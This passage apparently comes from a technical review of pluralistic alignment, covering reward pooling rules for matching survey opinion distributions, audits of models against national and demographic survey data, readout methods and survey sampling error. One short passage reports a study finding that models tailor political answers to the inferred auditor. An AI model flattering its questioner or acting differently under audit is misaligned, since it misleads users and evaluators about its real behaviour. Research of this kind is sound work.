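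PluralLLM's mean alignment score on unseen countries was also about 4% higher than the centralised run's. PluralLLM trained for 1,300 rounds and the centralised run for 1,300 epochs, so PluralLLM gave each country six times as much training in total. The centralised run converged, defined here as reaching 95% of its final loss, only 120 epochs before it ended, and may still have been improving. The extra training could explain the 4% difference, and a comparison that gave each country the same amount of training in both runs would test this.

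### From predicted shares to a reward

Two later papers use the trained predictor to reward a language model. One is the December 2025 study of preference aggregation by Srewa and colleagues, and the other is by Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*. The name stands for Adaptive Preference Pluralistic Alignment. The language model first learns to give the most popular answer across all groups. The main loop then repeats these steps:

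1. The language model reads a survey question and writes a share for every option, such as 0.65, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.
2. The server sends the question and these shares to every group.
3. Each group gives the predictor, whose weights no longer change, a few of its own answers, and the predictor estimates the group's shares.
4. Each group computes a reward that is higher the closer the two sets of shares are.
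5. The server pools the rewards into one number, and PPO adjusts the language model to increase it.

For OpinionQA, *APPA* uses the alignment score based on Wasserstein distance as the reward. For GlobalOpinionQA, it uses 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance used earlier. Format, such as whether the shares sum to 1, accounts for 15% of the final reward.

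Asking a model for the whole distribution of answers avoids pulling it towards the majority's answer. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports an experiment that instead rewarded the open model Qwen 3.5 9B for single answers according to their popularity. Its accuracy in matching survey answers rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, but the reward pushed it towards each country's most popular answer.

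Another solution, in *MaD-RL* (2026), rewards each sampled answer by its target share minus the share of the time the model currently gives it. If two answers have targets of 70% and 30% and the model gives them 90% and 10% of the time, their rewards are −0.2 and 0.2. This changes how often the model gives each answer, whereas the loop in *APPA* trains only the percentages the model writes when asked for them.

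### Rules for pooling the rewards

Let $r_g$ be the reward from group $g$, and let there be $N$ groups. The three simplest rules are

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_g r_g, \qquad \min_g r_g, \qquad \max_g r_g.$$

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, connect them with a single formula, alpha aggregation:

$$A_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha r_g}\Big).$$

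It approaches the minimum as $\alpha$ goes to $-\infty$, the average as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and the maximum as $\alpha$ goes to $\infty$. If each option's reward is the logarithm of its share in a group, then $\alpha = 1$ gives the logarithm of the average share, which is correct for groups of equal size. Setting $\alpha = 0$ averages the logarithms instead, which causes the error described in the theory section. This correspondence doesn't carry over to the loop, where each reward applies to a whole stated distribution rather than a single option.

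*APPA* gives each group its own $\alpha_g$, which is larger if the group's past rewards $h_g$ were lower:

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/0.1}}, \qquad A = \ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big).$$

After each step, $h_g$ becomes 80% of its old value plus 20% of the group's latest average reward. The server uses this rule only when the groups' rewards are unequal enough. It computes a fairness index, the average over questions of

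$$\frac{1}{1 + (\sigma/\mu)^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the groups' rewards for a question. At 0.99 or above, the server takes a plain average.

Suppose the predictor estimates that 90%, 80% and 20% of three equal-sized groups would answer yes to a yes-or-no question. If the language model outputs 70%, the rewards based on Wasserstein distance are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. If past rewards were the same, the three values of $\alpha_g$ are 0.047, 0.017 and 0.936.

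| Rule | Pooled reward for stating 70% | Stated share with the best result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.733 | 80% |
| Minimum | 0.500 | 55% |
| Maximum | 0.900 | 20%, 80% or 90% |
| Alpha aggregation, $\alpha = -10$ | 0.603 | 57% |
| Adaptive | 0.196 | About 59% |

Training would settle at the adaptive figure of 59% if every question divided the groups in this way. The low pooled reward of 0.196 is harmless, because the program rescales rewards within each batch. A small improvement for the third group would raise the pooled reward about 30 times as much as the same improvement for the first, so with gaps this large the adaptive rule acts much like the minimum. With a gap of 0.02 between past rewards, the ratio between two groups' $\alpha_g$ would be only 1.2, and the rule would be close to a plain average.

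No rule in the table selects 63%, the true share of yes answers across the three groups combined. Averaging rewards based on Wasserstein distance selects the median of the groups' shares, here 80%, so the third group's share could rise from 20% to 60% without changing the result. Averaging would select 66% with Jensen-Shannon divergence and 63% with forward KL divergence, which the December study also tried.

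Other researchers had used worst-group objectives before. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) sort people into clusters by their comparisons, train a reward model for each cluster, and at each step update the policy for the cluster with the lowest expected reward. They tested this with users simulated by GPT-4. With ten majority users for every minority user, a policy trained on a single reward model beat the original model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The MaxMin-RLHF policy raised these win rates to 57.5% for the majority and 60% for the minority.

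Both groups could gain because one response can satisfy different wishes. In a smaller test, 80% of users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a review can be both positive and short. But if the model has to state a share, a single number can't match both a group whose share is 90% and one whose share is 20%.

The method of Ramesh and colleagues multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with the group's loss, so groups that the model serves badly gain influence. *APPA* describes this as updating for only the group with the highest loss, but in the published algorithm every group keeps some weight. The method also puts the group's identity in the prompt, which lets one model answer differently for each group. But its training pairs for GlobalOpinionQA match a country's most popular answer with a random alternative, so the model doesn't learn what share of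 people chose each answer.

### Results for the worst-off group

The December study used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and all the countries in GlobalOpinionQA. With the Wasserstein reward, adaptive pooling and plain averaging gave the same mean distance (0.05), worst-off group's distance (0.06) and fairness index (0.99). This is probably because the server in that version switched to a plain average at a fairness index of 0.9. The model's index was already 0.98 before PPO began, so the adaptive rule may never have operated.

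The study also writes the Wasserstein and KL rewards as distances, for which lower is better. The smallest distance belongs to the best-served group, so it isn't clear which group the "minimum" rule protected in those runs. *APPA* removes the ambiguity by subtracting the distance from 1. It also raises the threshold to 0.99.

*APPA* tests Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B on both datasets. The model outputs a share for each option in one task and ranks the options in the other. The ranking score gives credit for each option in exactly the right place, with more for the top places. The table gives the worst-off group's score on held-out questions.

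| Task and model | Before PPO | Average | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| Shares, GlobalOpinionQA, Llama | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.834 |
| Shares, GlobalOpinionQA, Qwen | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.809 |
| Shares, OpinionQA, Gemma | 0.714 | 0.823 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Shares, OpinionQA, Llama | 0.601 | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.841 |
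| Ranking, GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Ranking, GlobalOpinionQA, Llama | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Ranking, GlobalOpinionQA, Qwen | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| Ranking, OpinionQA, Gemma | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| Ranking, OpinionQA, Llama | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| Ranking, OpinionQA, Qwen | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

The abstract reports a gain of up to 28% over averaging for the worst-off group. This matches Gemma's result on the GlobalOpinionQA ranking task, where the score was 0.461, compared with 0.359 for averaging. But Gemma scored 0.434 before any of this training, so the gain over the starting point was 6%. For stated shares, the table shows gains over averaging of 2% to 4% for Gemma and Llama and 15% for Qwen.

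In the OpinionQA ranking task, adaptive pooling did not achieve the best worst-group score for any model. For Gemma and Qwen, the version trained only on the most popular answers did slightly better than all three pooling rules. When estimating answer shares on OpinionQA, Qwen had a higher average score with the minimum rule (0.823) than with adaptive pooling (0.780). Srewa and colleagues suggest that Qwen was too small to respond well to the reward.

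Surprisingly, the minimum rule often does worse for the worst-off group than the adaptive rule does. This may be partly because the minimum rule uses the lowest reward on each question separately, while the table gives the lowest group average over all questions. Chance may also contribute, since the tables give one figure per configuration and no margin of error.

The fairness index deserves less weight than these scores. For stated shares on GlobalOpinionQA, averaging has a lower index than the minimum rule for all three models on all three measures of closeness. In eight of these nine comparisons, the difference is between 0.0300 and 0.0302. The difference would not normally be so constant across separately trained models, and the paper doesn't explain it. The index can also be high when answers are inaccurate, because it equals 1 whenever all groups receive the same reward, even a low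 one.

### One answer for every country

The December prompt asks for the options that "a typical group" is more likely to choose. The prompts in *APPA* use the same phrase, and none of these prompts names a group, so the language model can't give Nigeria and Germany different answers. The predictor estimates each country's shares separately, but the loop combines them into one compromise.

The American and Spanish answers on military force show how much this limits the scores. Their normalised Wasserstein distance is 0.309, so the distances from any single answer to the two countries' answers must add up to at least 0.309. The average score therefore can't exceed 0.85, however well the model is trained. Stating the American shares gives scores of 1 for the United States and 0.69 for Spain, while stating the midpoint gives both countries 0.85, so the two answers have the same average. The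 minimum rule selects the midpoint, which matches neither country's answers.

Naming the country in the prompt and using only that country's reward would remove both the conflict and the need for the server to pool anything. A compromise makes sense if a system must give everybody the same answer, but then the weights need a justification. Equal weights give a small country as much influence as a large one. They also make influence depend on how the groups are drawn, since, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence. In OpinionQA, where the groups overlap, one person's answers can also count towards several rewards.

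The targets are also predictions, because many countries have answers to only some of the questions and the predictor fills the gaps. *APPA* also uses these predictions as a proxy for the truth when it scores the finished model. If 60% of people in a country would say yes but the predictor estimates 70%, training rewards the model for stating 70%, and that answer gets a perfect score in the evaluation.

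Some prediction errors would also make the compromise look better than it is. If the predictor pulls every country towards the average, as GPO did for liberals on climate change, the predicted distributions are closer together than the real ones, and one answer can score well against all of them. Scoring the model against the actual survey shares, for the countries that answered each held-out question, would show whether this had happened.

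## Measurements: what models express and what surveys record

An audit compares a language model's answers to survey questions with people's answers. It tests the model as its developer released it, whereas most of the methods described so far begin with training on survey data.

### Whose opinions released models match

The first large audits appeared in 2023, when Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models with American respondents and Durmus and colleagues compared models with the populations of many countries. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings. The models' answers were closest to those of people in Western countries. Within the United States, the match varied with education, religion and income, and OpenAI's models agreed best with the kinds of people whose judgements had been used to train them. Naming a group in the prompt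 moved the answers only partway towards that group's. The models also gave less varied answers than real members of the group, and some answers relied on stereotypes.

Later audits found a similar geographical pattern. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used the World Values Survey to test seven models on 64 countries. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) found that the models matched the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland best, and Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh worst. Asking in a country's own language improved the match slightly.

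In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had models answer as individual respondents with given demographic profiles, then added up the answers for each group. They tested several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of individual answers that each model predicted correctly, followed by the Wasserstein distance for groups. The first three models had three examples in the prompt, and the fourth is a small open model that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned.

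| Model | Lin and colleagues' own survey | China Household Income Project | US General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.9%, 1.79 | 54.3%, 1.70 | 33.9%, 1.03 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.0%, 1.65 | 48.0%, 1.73 | 34.6%, 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.9%, 1.85 | 45.3%, 1.65 | 35.2%, 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 55.5%, 0.05 | 67.2%, 0.07 | 51.5%, 0.18 |

These distances are not normalised, so a value of 1.79 means that the average answer would have to move almost two places along the scale. The fine-tuned model had trained on other records from the same surveys, which gave it a large advantage. It still got nearly half of the individual answers wrong in two of the three surveys, yet its group distributions were close to the real ones, which is possible because individual errors can cancel out when answers are combined.

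Czolgowski and Iyasele tested whether models favour the country they come from. They used three fairly small open models: Gemma3-12B from the United States, Bielik-11B from Poland and Qwen3-4B from China. Each model answered one question from the World Values Survey, "How important is God in your life?", on a scale from 1 to 10. It answered 100 times for each of 63 personas, which were short descriptions of a person by country, sex, age and education. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which was not in that round of the survey. The table gives the mean normalised Wasserstein distances.

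| Model | Chinese personas | Slovak personas | American personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model did best on its home country, and the Chinese model, Qwen, did worst on China. In the survey, 52% of Chinese respondents answered 1, but Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8 for them. Czolgowski and Iyasele think the other two models did well on China because Chinese respondents' answers are concentrated at one end of the scale, which suits models that give nearly the same answer every time.

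However, Czolgowski and Iyasele's description of Gemma's answers doesn't fit the table. They write that Gemma answered 7 for almost every persona, including the Chinese ones. The Chinese mean is 2.8, so a model that always answered 7 would have a normalised distance of at least 4.2/9, or 0.47, not the reported 0.199. One question about religion also can't establish how well a model represents a country's opinions in general.

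They then took Bielik's five worst-matched personas, all American, and fine-tuned the model on those personas' most popular answers to questions that weren't about religion. The distance for these five fell by 16.8% on average. Afterwards the five worst-matched personas were all elderly Chinese people, so checking only the original five would have missed the new errors.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compares answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four other models with those of Democrats and Republicans. Its thesis, as stated in the title, is that a model's answers depend partly on who seems to be asking. If so, the answers a model gives in an audit may differ from those it gives an ordinary user.

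*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, the newest models with published results, on European surveys. The prompt gave the national shares for a question, and the model estimated the shares for one group, such as an age band. On new questions, the mean total variation distance was 0.037 for Opus 5 and 0.033 for Opus 5.5. Imam's own model, which a company founded by Imam sells as part of a simulation platform, scored 0.047. On questions from surveys that Imam's model had trained on, all three scored about 0.061.

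These distances are small mainly because the prompt contains most of the answer. On a larger set of new questions, forecasting the national shares for every group gave a distance of only 0.056. A more demanding test is whether a model moves the national figure in the right direction for each group. Imam counted only group differences too large to be sampling error, and gave half a point when a model left the figure unchanged. The Claude models scored 79% to 83%, compared with 77% for a simple statistical model that added each group's usual difference from the national figure.

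### Three ways to read a distribution from a model

The results of an audit depend heavily on the readout method, meaning how the researcher obtains a distribution from the model. Meister and colleagues compared three:

- **Token probabilities.** The researcher takes the probabilities that the model assigns to "A", "B" and so on as the next token.
- **A list of samples.** The model writes 30 answers in a row, such as ABBBAABD, and the researcher counts the letters.
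- **Stated percentages.** The model writes a share for each option.

One experiment used a biased coin to compare three ways of measuring the distribution a model expresses: its token probabilities, lists of simulated flips, and the percentages it states. The prompt gave the probability of heads and asked the model to simulate a flip, so the model needed no knowledge of public opinion. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the token for heads should have a probability of 0.7. The token probabilities were far from the odds in the prompt, while the lists and stated percentages were much closer. A poor match between token probabilities and a survey therefore doesn't show that a model lacks information about the group.

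Surveys gave the same ranking. The table shows mean total variation distances over OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new set of questions about books. The prompts named a group, and some also included five examples of that group's answers.

| Readout method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| List of 30 samples | 0.278 | 0.318 | 0.328 |
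| Token probabilities, temperature adjusted | 0.273 | 0.296 | 0.469 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.455 | 0.495 |

All three models' raw token probabilities did worse than a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share and scores 0.363. Adjusting the temperature removed half of GPT-4's error, so that half must have come from overconfidence. It barely helped Llama 3, whose probabilities must have been wrong in other ways.

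Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two rows the knowledge-to-simulation gap. They define it as

$$\frac{\text{distance for the list of samples}}{\text{distance for stated percentages}} - 1.$$

For GPT-4 the gap is 0.278/0.229 − 1, or 21%. It is 44% for the 2024 version of Claude Opus and 9% for GPT-3.5. A small gap isn't necessarily a good sign, since GPT-3.5 did poorly by both methods.

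Part of the gap may come from the small number of samples. Meister and colleagues calculate that 30 random draws from the true distribution would have an average distance of 0.115 from it. If this error combines with GPT-4's error of 0.229 as independent errors usually do, the total is $\sqrt{0.229^2 + 0.115^2}$, or about 0.26, an increase that would account for roughly half of GPT-4's gap. But a model could avoid most of this sampling error by using each letter in the right proportion instead of writing its list at random.

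Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to estimate how groups had answered the OpinionQA and book questions. The workers' mean distance was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 and 0.219 for Claude Opus when the models stated percentages. Meister and colleagues don't find the models' better performance reassuring, because people are known to be poor judges of what their political opponents think.

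### Repeats on newer models

Several studies from 2026 have repeated the comparison. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) used GPT-4o, an older model, for most of its tests. GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of 200 requests for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When asked to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it chose A every time.

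They then gave the model 100 questions from OpinionQA. The mean total variation distance from the survey was 0.46 when the model answered each question as 100 different personas, and 0.22 when it stated the percentages in a single response. Choosing personas to match the people who had answered each question didn't help (0.48). The main problem was that each persona's answers hardly varied. In a check with 50 repeated calls, 57% of persona-question combinations produced the same answer every time.

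A higher temperature can't realistically fix this. For some of the artificial targets, the top option's logit was more than 14 points above the next one. Under softmax, turning a gap of 14 into a 70–30 split requires a temperature of $14/\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Changing the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt worked better, reducing the distance from 0.46 to 0.36.

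Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had gone through post-training, the later stage that makes them follow instructions. They used 59 Pew questions about the economy. In one test the models stated percentages. In the other they answered in their own words as survey participants, and another language model assigned each answer to one of the survey's options. These are the mean total variation distances:

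| Model | Stated, base | Stated, post-trained | Free text, base | Free text, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.142 | | |

A uniform guess has a distance of 0.271. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the study's best result, about half that distance, when it stated percentages. Post-training improved two of the three open models at stating percentages but made all three much worse at producing varied answers. The base models' free-text answers were only about as close as a uniform guess by this measure, but they did better by Wasserstein distance, so their errors tended to fall on neighbouring options.

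Jang and colleagues found that models match target distributions less closely as post-training proceeds. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers have released a model from each stage, the average distance from artificial targets such as a fair coin rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after training on example responses, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Preference collapse, the tendency of RLHF to favour majorities, can't be the whole explanation, because the distance also rose sharply for Mistral-7B, whose public description mentions no RLHF.

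Asking models to state percentages does not always work better than sampling their answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026), which covers tasks from behavioural science, reports that most general-purpose models came closer to people when they stated percentages, but models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second by sampling and last by stated percentages. In the tests by Kambhatla and colleagues, the small model OLMo-2-7B also did better on OpinionQA with sampled answers than with stated percentages.

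The methods also measure different things. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) argues that stated percentages match the distribution of human opinion more closely, while token probabilities reflect what the model itself would answer. If a model states that 30% of Americans hold some view, this is its estimate of public opinion, and it might never express the view itself. Audits of a model's estimates and audits of its own answers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both be correct. The 2023 audits used token probabilities, while *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* used stated percentages, so differences between their results don't necessarily show that models have improved.

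### What scores for separate questions miss

Every distance so far compares one question at a time. Suppose half of a town's residents want a larger library budget and half want free entry to the museum. These could be the same people, or every resident could want exactly one of the two. A predictor that outputs 50% for both questions would be perfect in either case, but in the first case half the town would support a proposal to do both, and in the second nobody would.

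Williams and colleagues tested whether models reproduce such relationships. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, and people from Germany, the United States, Latin America and the Middle East. They compared two ways of making the small model Phi-3-mini represent a group, a persona prompt and OpinionGPT. OpinionGPT is a set of fine-tuned versions of the model, each trained on posts from a Reddit forum where members of one group answer questions. Each version answered every question 500 times.

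For each of the 175 questions with ordered answers, they calculated every group's mean answer. For each pair of questions, they then correlated these means across the ten groups, which gave 15,225 correlations for the survey and as many for each method. They measured how closely each method's correlations followed the survey's. A perfect match is 1 in the table's second column and 0 in its third.

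| Source of the answers | Agreement with the survey's correlations | Typical error in a correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Survey answers shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| One half of the respondents against the other half | 0.999 | 0.006 |

Persona prompts and OpinionGPT were both much closer to the shuffled data than to the real data. OpinionGPT matched the answers to separate questions better for eight of the ten groups, but it was worse at reproducing which opinions go together. When Williams and colleagues combined the questions into 12 topics, agreement was 0.240 for persona prompts and −0.018 for OpinionGPT.

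The study used only one small model, and larger ones may do better. It also correlated group averages rather than individuals' answers. Simulated liberals and conservatives could differ in the right way on two questions even if no simulated liberal gave a believable pair of answers. Testing individuals would require a model to answer the whole survey as one person, with its earlier answers in the prompt, as Williams and colleagues suggest. Such a test would not apply to GPO, because GPO predicts how a group's answers are distributed on each question separately and doesn't predict which answers occur together.

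Averages over options can hide errors too. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group splits 70%, 20% and 10% across three answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model predicts that nobody will choose an answer that one person in ten chose. The table compares this prediction with a second one that scores equally well on two of the four measures. The alignment score assumes the options are ordered.

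| Prediction | Total variation | Alignment score, Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon distance | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 30%, 0% | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.239 | infinite |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.100 | 0.027 |

Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting missing answers separately from the overall distance. Whether an answer is missing depends partly on the readout method. Softmax never gives an option a share of exactly zero, but a model that states percentages can write 0%, and sampling can miss an answer by chance. With five random samples, the number Kambhatla and colleagues used, an answer with a true share of 10% fails to appear 59% of the time ($0.9^5$), compared with 4% of the time with 30 samples.

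### How exact the survey figures are

The observed shares are themselves estimates, because a survey reaches only a sample of each group. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, an option with a share of $p$ has a 95% margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Imam uses this formula to decide which group differences are too large to be chance. Suppose a survey includes 100 members of a religious minority and 50 of them choose "never justified". The margin of error is $1.96 \times \sqrt{0.25/100}$, or 9.8 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 40% and 60%. If 10 of them choose "often justified", the margin is 5.9 points, and the true share could plausibly be as low as 4% or as high as 16%. Halving either margin would take 400 respondents.

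Survey weights usually widen the margin of error. A common approximation replaces $n$ with an effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 50 of the 100 people have a weight of 1 and the other 50 have a weight of 3, the effective size is $200^2/500$, or 80, and the margin for a share of 50% rises to 11 points.

Even a perfect predictor would not match a survey exactly, because the survey samples only part of the population. Suh and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate how close it could come. They repeatedly drew new samples from the people who had answered and measured how far each one was from the original. The mean Wasserstein distance was 0.031 for OpinionQA and 0.033 for the General Social Survey. Their best fine-tuned model closed 57% of the gap between a uniform guess and this limit on OpinionQA and 64% on the General Social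 Survey.

If GPO's scores are on the same scale, its best alignment score on OpinionQA, 0.946, corresponds to a distance of 0.054 and leaves little room for improvement. But a predictor trained on overlapping groups can come closer to the survey figures than the limit from sampling error suggests. If the sample happens to include unusually religious Southerners, the figures for the South, Protestants and Republicans are all affected. A predictor that has learned from two of these groups can reproduce the same chance error in the third.

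The limit also depends on the size of the group. If only 100 Spaniards had answered the question on military force, their shares would differ from the true ones by an average total variation distance of about 0.06. Imam reports about the same distance, 0.061, for Claude on familiar surveys, so for groups of this size most of the measured error could come from the survey. In Czolgowski and Iyasele's study, the 95% interval for a persona's distance was about 0.30 wide with 10 respondents and less than 0.05 wide with more than 300. They dropped 9 of their 72 personas because fewer than 10 people matched each one. Sampling error affects all methods tested on the same data, so a small difference between two methods can still be real if it holds over many questions.

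Survey data also has problems that larger samples don't fix. Wu and Bodhwani list question wording, answer order, translation and interview method. Part of the difference between two countries' answers may come from how the question was translated. Meister and colleagues add that some people give the answer they consider socially acceptable. A predictor that matches the survey perfectly will reproduce these distortions.

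How a study handles refusals also changes the target distribution. Grief-Albert and colleagues drop refusals and rescale the remaining shares, and Czolgowski and Iyasele also drop "don't know" answers. If 40% of a group say yes, 40% say no and 20% don't know, rescaling gives the same even split as a group in which half say yes and half say no. Models also refuse some questions. Czolgowski and Iyasele avoided homosexuality and abortion partly because models might decline to answer, so their audit leaves out some of the topics on which cultures differ most.

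Survey data also goes out of date. The Pew poll that Grief-Albert and colleagues used dates from 2019, while the models had trained on text up to 2024 or 2025. A model that correctly described opinion in 2025 would lose points wherever opinion had changed since 2019. Differences between groups may be more stable than the overall level of opinion. On recent surveys that mostly repeated earlier questions, Imam took each group's previous gap from the national figure and added it to the new national figure. The resulting distance was 0.041, compared with 0.051 for the national figure alone and 0.037 to 0.039 for the Claude models. Old group data was still useful when combined with the new national figure.

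Respondents can't choose an answer that the survey doesn't offer. If a question lists only "raise", "keep" and "cut" for the library budget, residents who want to close one branch and expand another have to pick an answer that doesn't match their view or decline to answer. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a dataset can include a wide range of people and still record a narrow range of opinions.

### Demographic labels and stereotypes

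Many of these audits name a group in the prompt to get the model to answer as its members would. Kambhatla and colleagues tested whether this label helps by comparing prompts with and without it. Across their five main models, the label raised the average alignment score by only one percentage point when the models stated percentages, and left it unchanged when answers were sampled repeatedly. Results varied widely between individual models and surveys. When answers were collected from differently worded prompts, the label raised Qwen-2.5-72B's score on the Wellcome questions from 57.7% to 66.0%, but lowered OLMo-2-7B's score on the World Values Survey from 75.3% to 58.3%.

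Asking a model to answer as a member of a group can produce stereotypes. Meister and colleagues asked 346 people how likely they were to read various books, from a list of 235, and had models answer the same question as Democrats or Republicans. On average, the models gave Democrats a 25% chance of answering "very likely" and a 13% chance of answering "very unlikely", but the true figures were 12% and 33%. Adding examples of how Democrats had rated similar books greatly reduced the error.

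Grief-Albert and colleagues measured exaggeration directly, by comparing the distances between groups' simulated answers with those between their real ones. The groups included Democrats, Republicans, Protestants and people with high incomes. In the free-text test, the post-trained models roughly doubled the differences between groups, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their true size. The base models were also better at ranking which groups were furthest apart.

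Models that exaggerate differences between groups often also show too little variety within each group. In Williams and colleagues' study, persona prompts made answers less varied than those of the same model without a persona, and sometimes reduced them to a single stereotyped answer. By contrast, OpinionGPT's answers often showed more disagreement within a group than the survey recorded.

These results favour methods that learn from a group's actual answers, as GPO does, over methods that rely on the group's label. Labels can still be useful, since the SubPOP models learned to use them well after training on thousands of survey questions. Czolgowski and Iyasele also cite a finding that traits such as age, gender and education explain less than 10% of the variation in people's answers on most subjective tasks. Even an accurate distribution of a group's answers is therefore a poor guide to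 what any particular member thinks.

### From multiple choice to free text

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between A, B, C and D. Meister and colleagues note that models can express different opinions in free text than in multiple-choice answers. They kept to multiple choice because long answers are hard to score, models often refuse to write about controversial subjects, and it isn't clear what a typical user would ask.

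The best evidence on free text is a test by Grief-Albert and colleagues, in which post-trained models gave much less varied answers than base models. Token probabilities for the multiple-choice options gave the same overall result, so the finding doesn't depend on the format. The post-trained models' answers were also 8 to 14 times as similar to each other in their word pairs. Jang and colleagues found the same lack of variety in five open-ended survey tasks, where rewording the question made the answers more varied but changing the spacing and punctuation did not.

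The exact distances for free text are less certain. The program that sorted the answers into survey options agreed only moderately well with a human expert (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The models also answered freely, while the people Pew surveyed chose from a list, and some of them might have said something different in their own words. A fairer test would be to ask models and people the same open question and sort all the answers in the same way.
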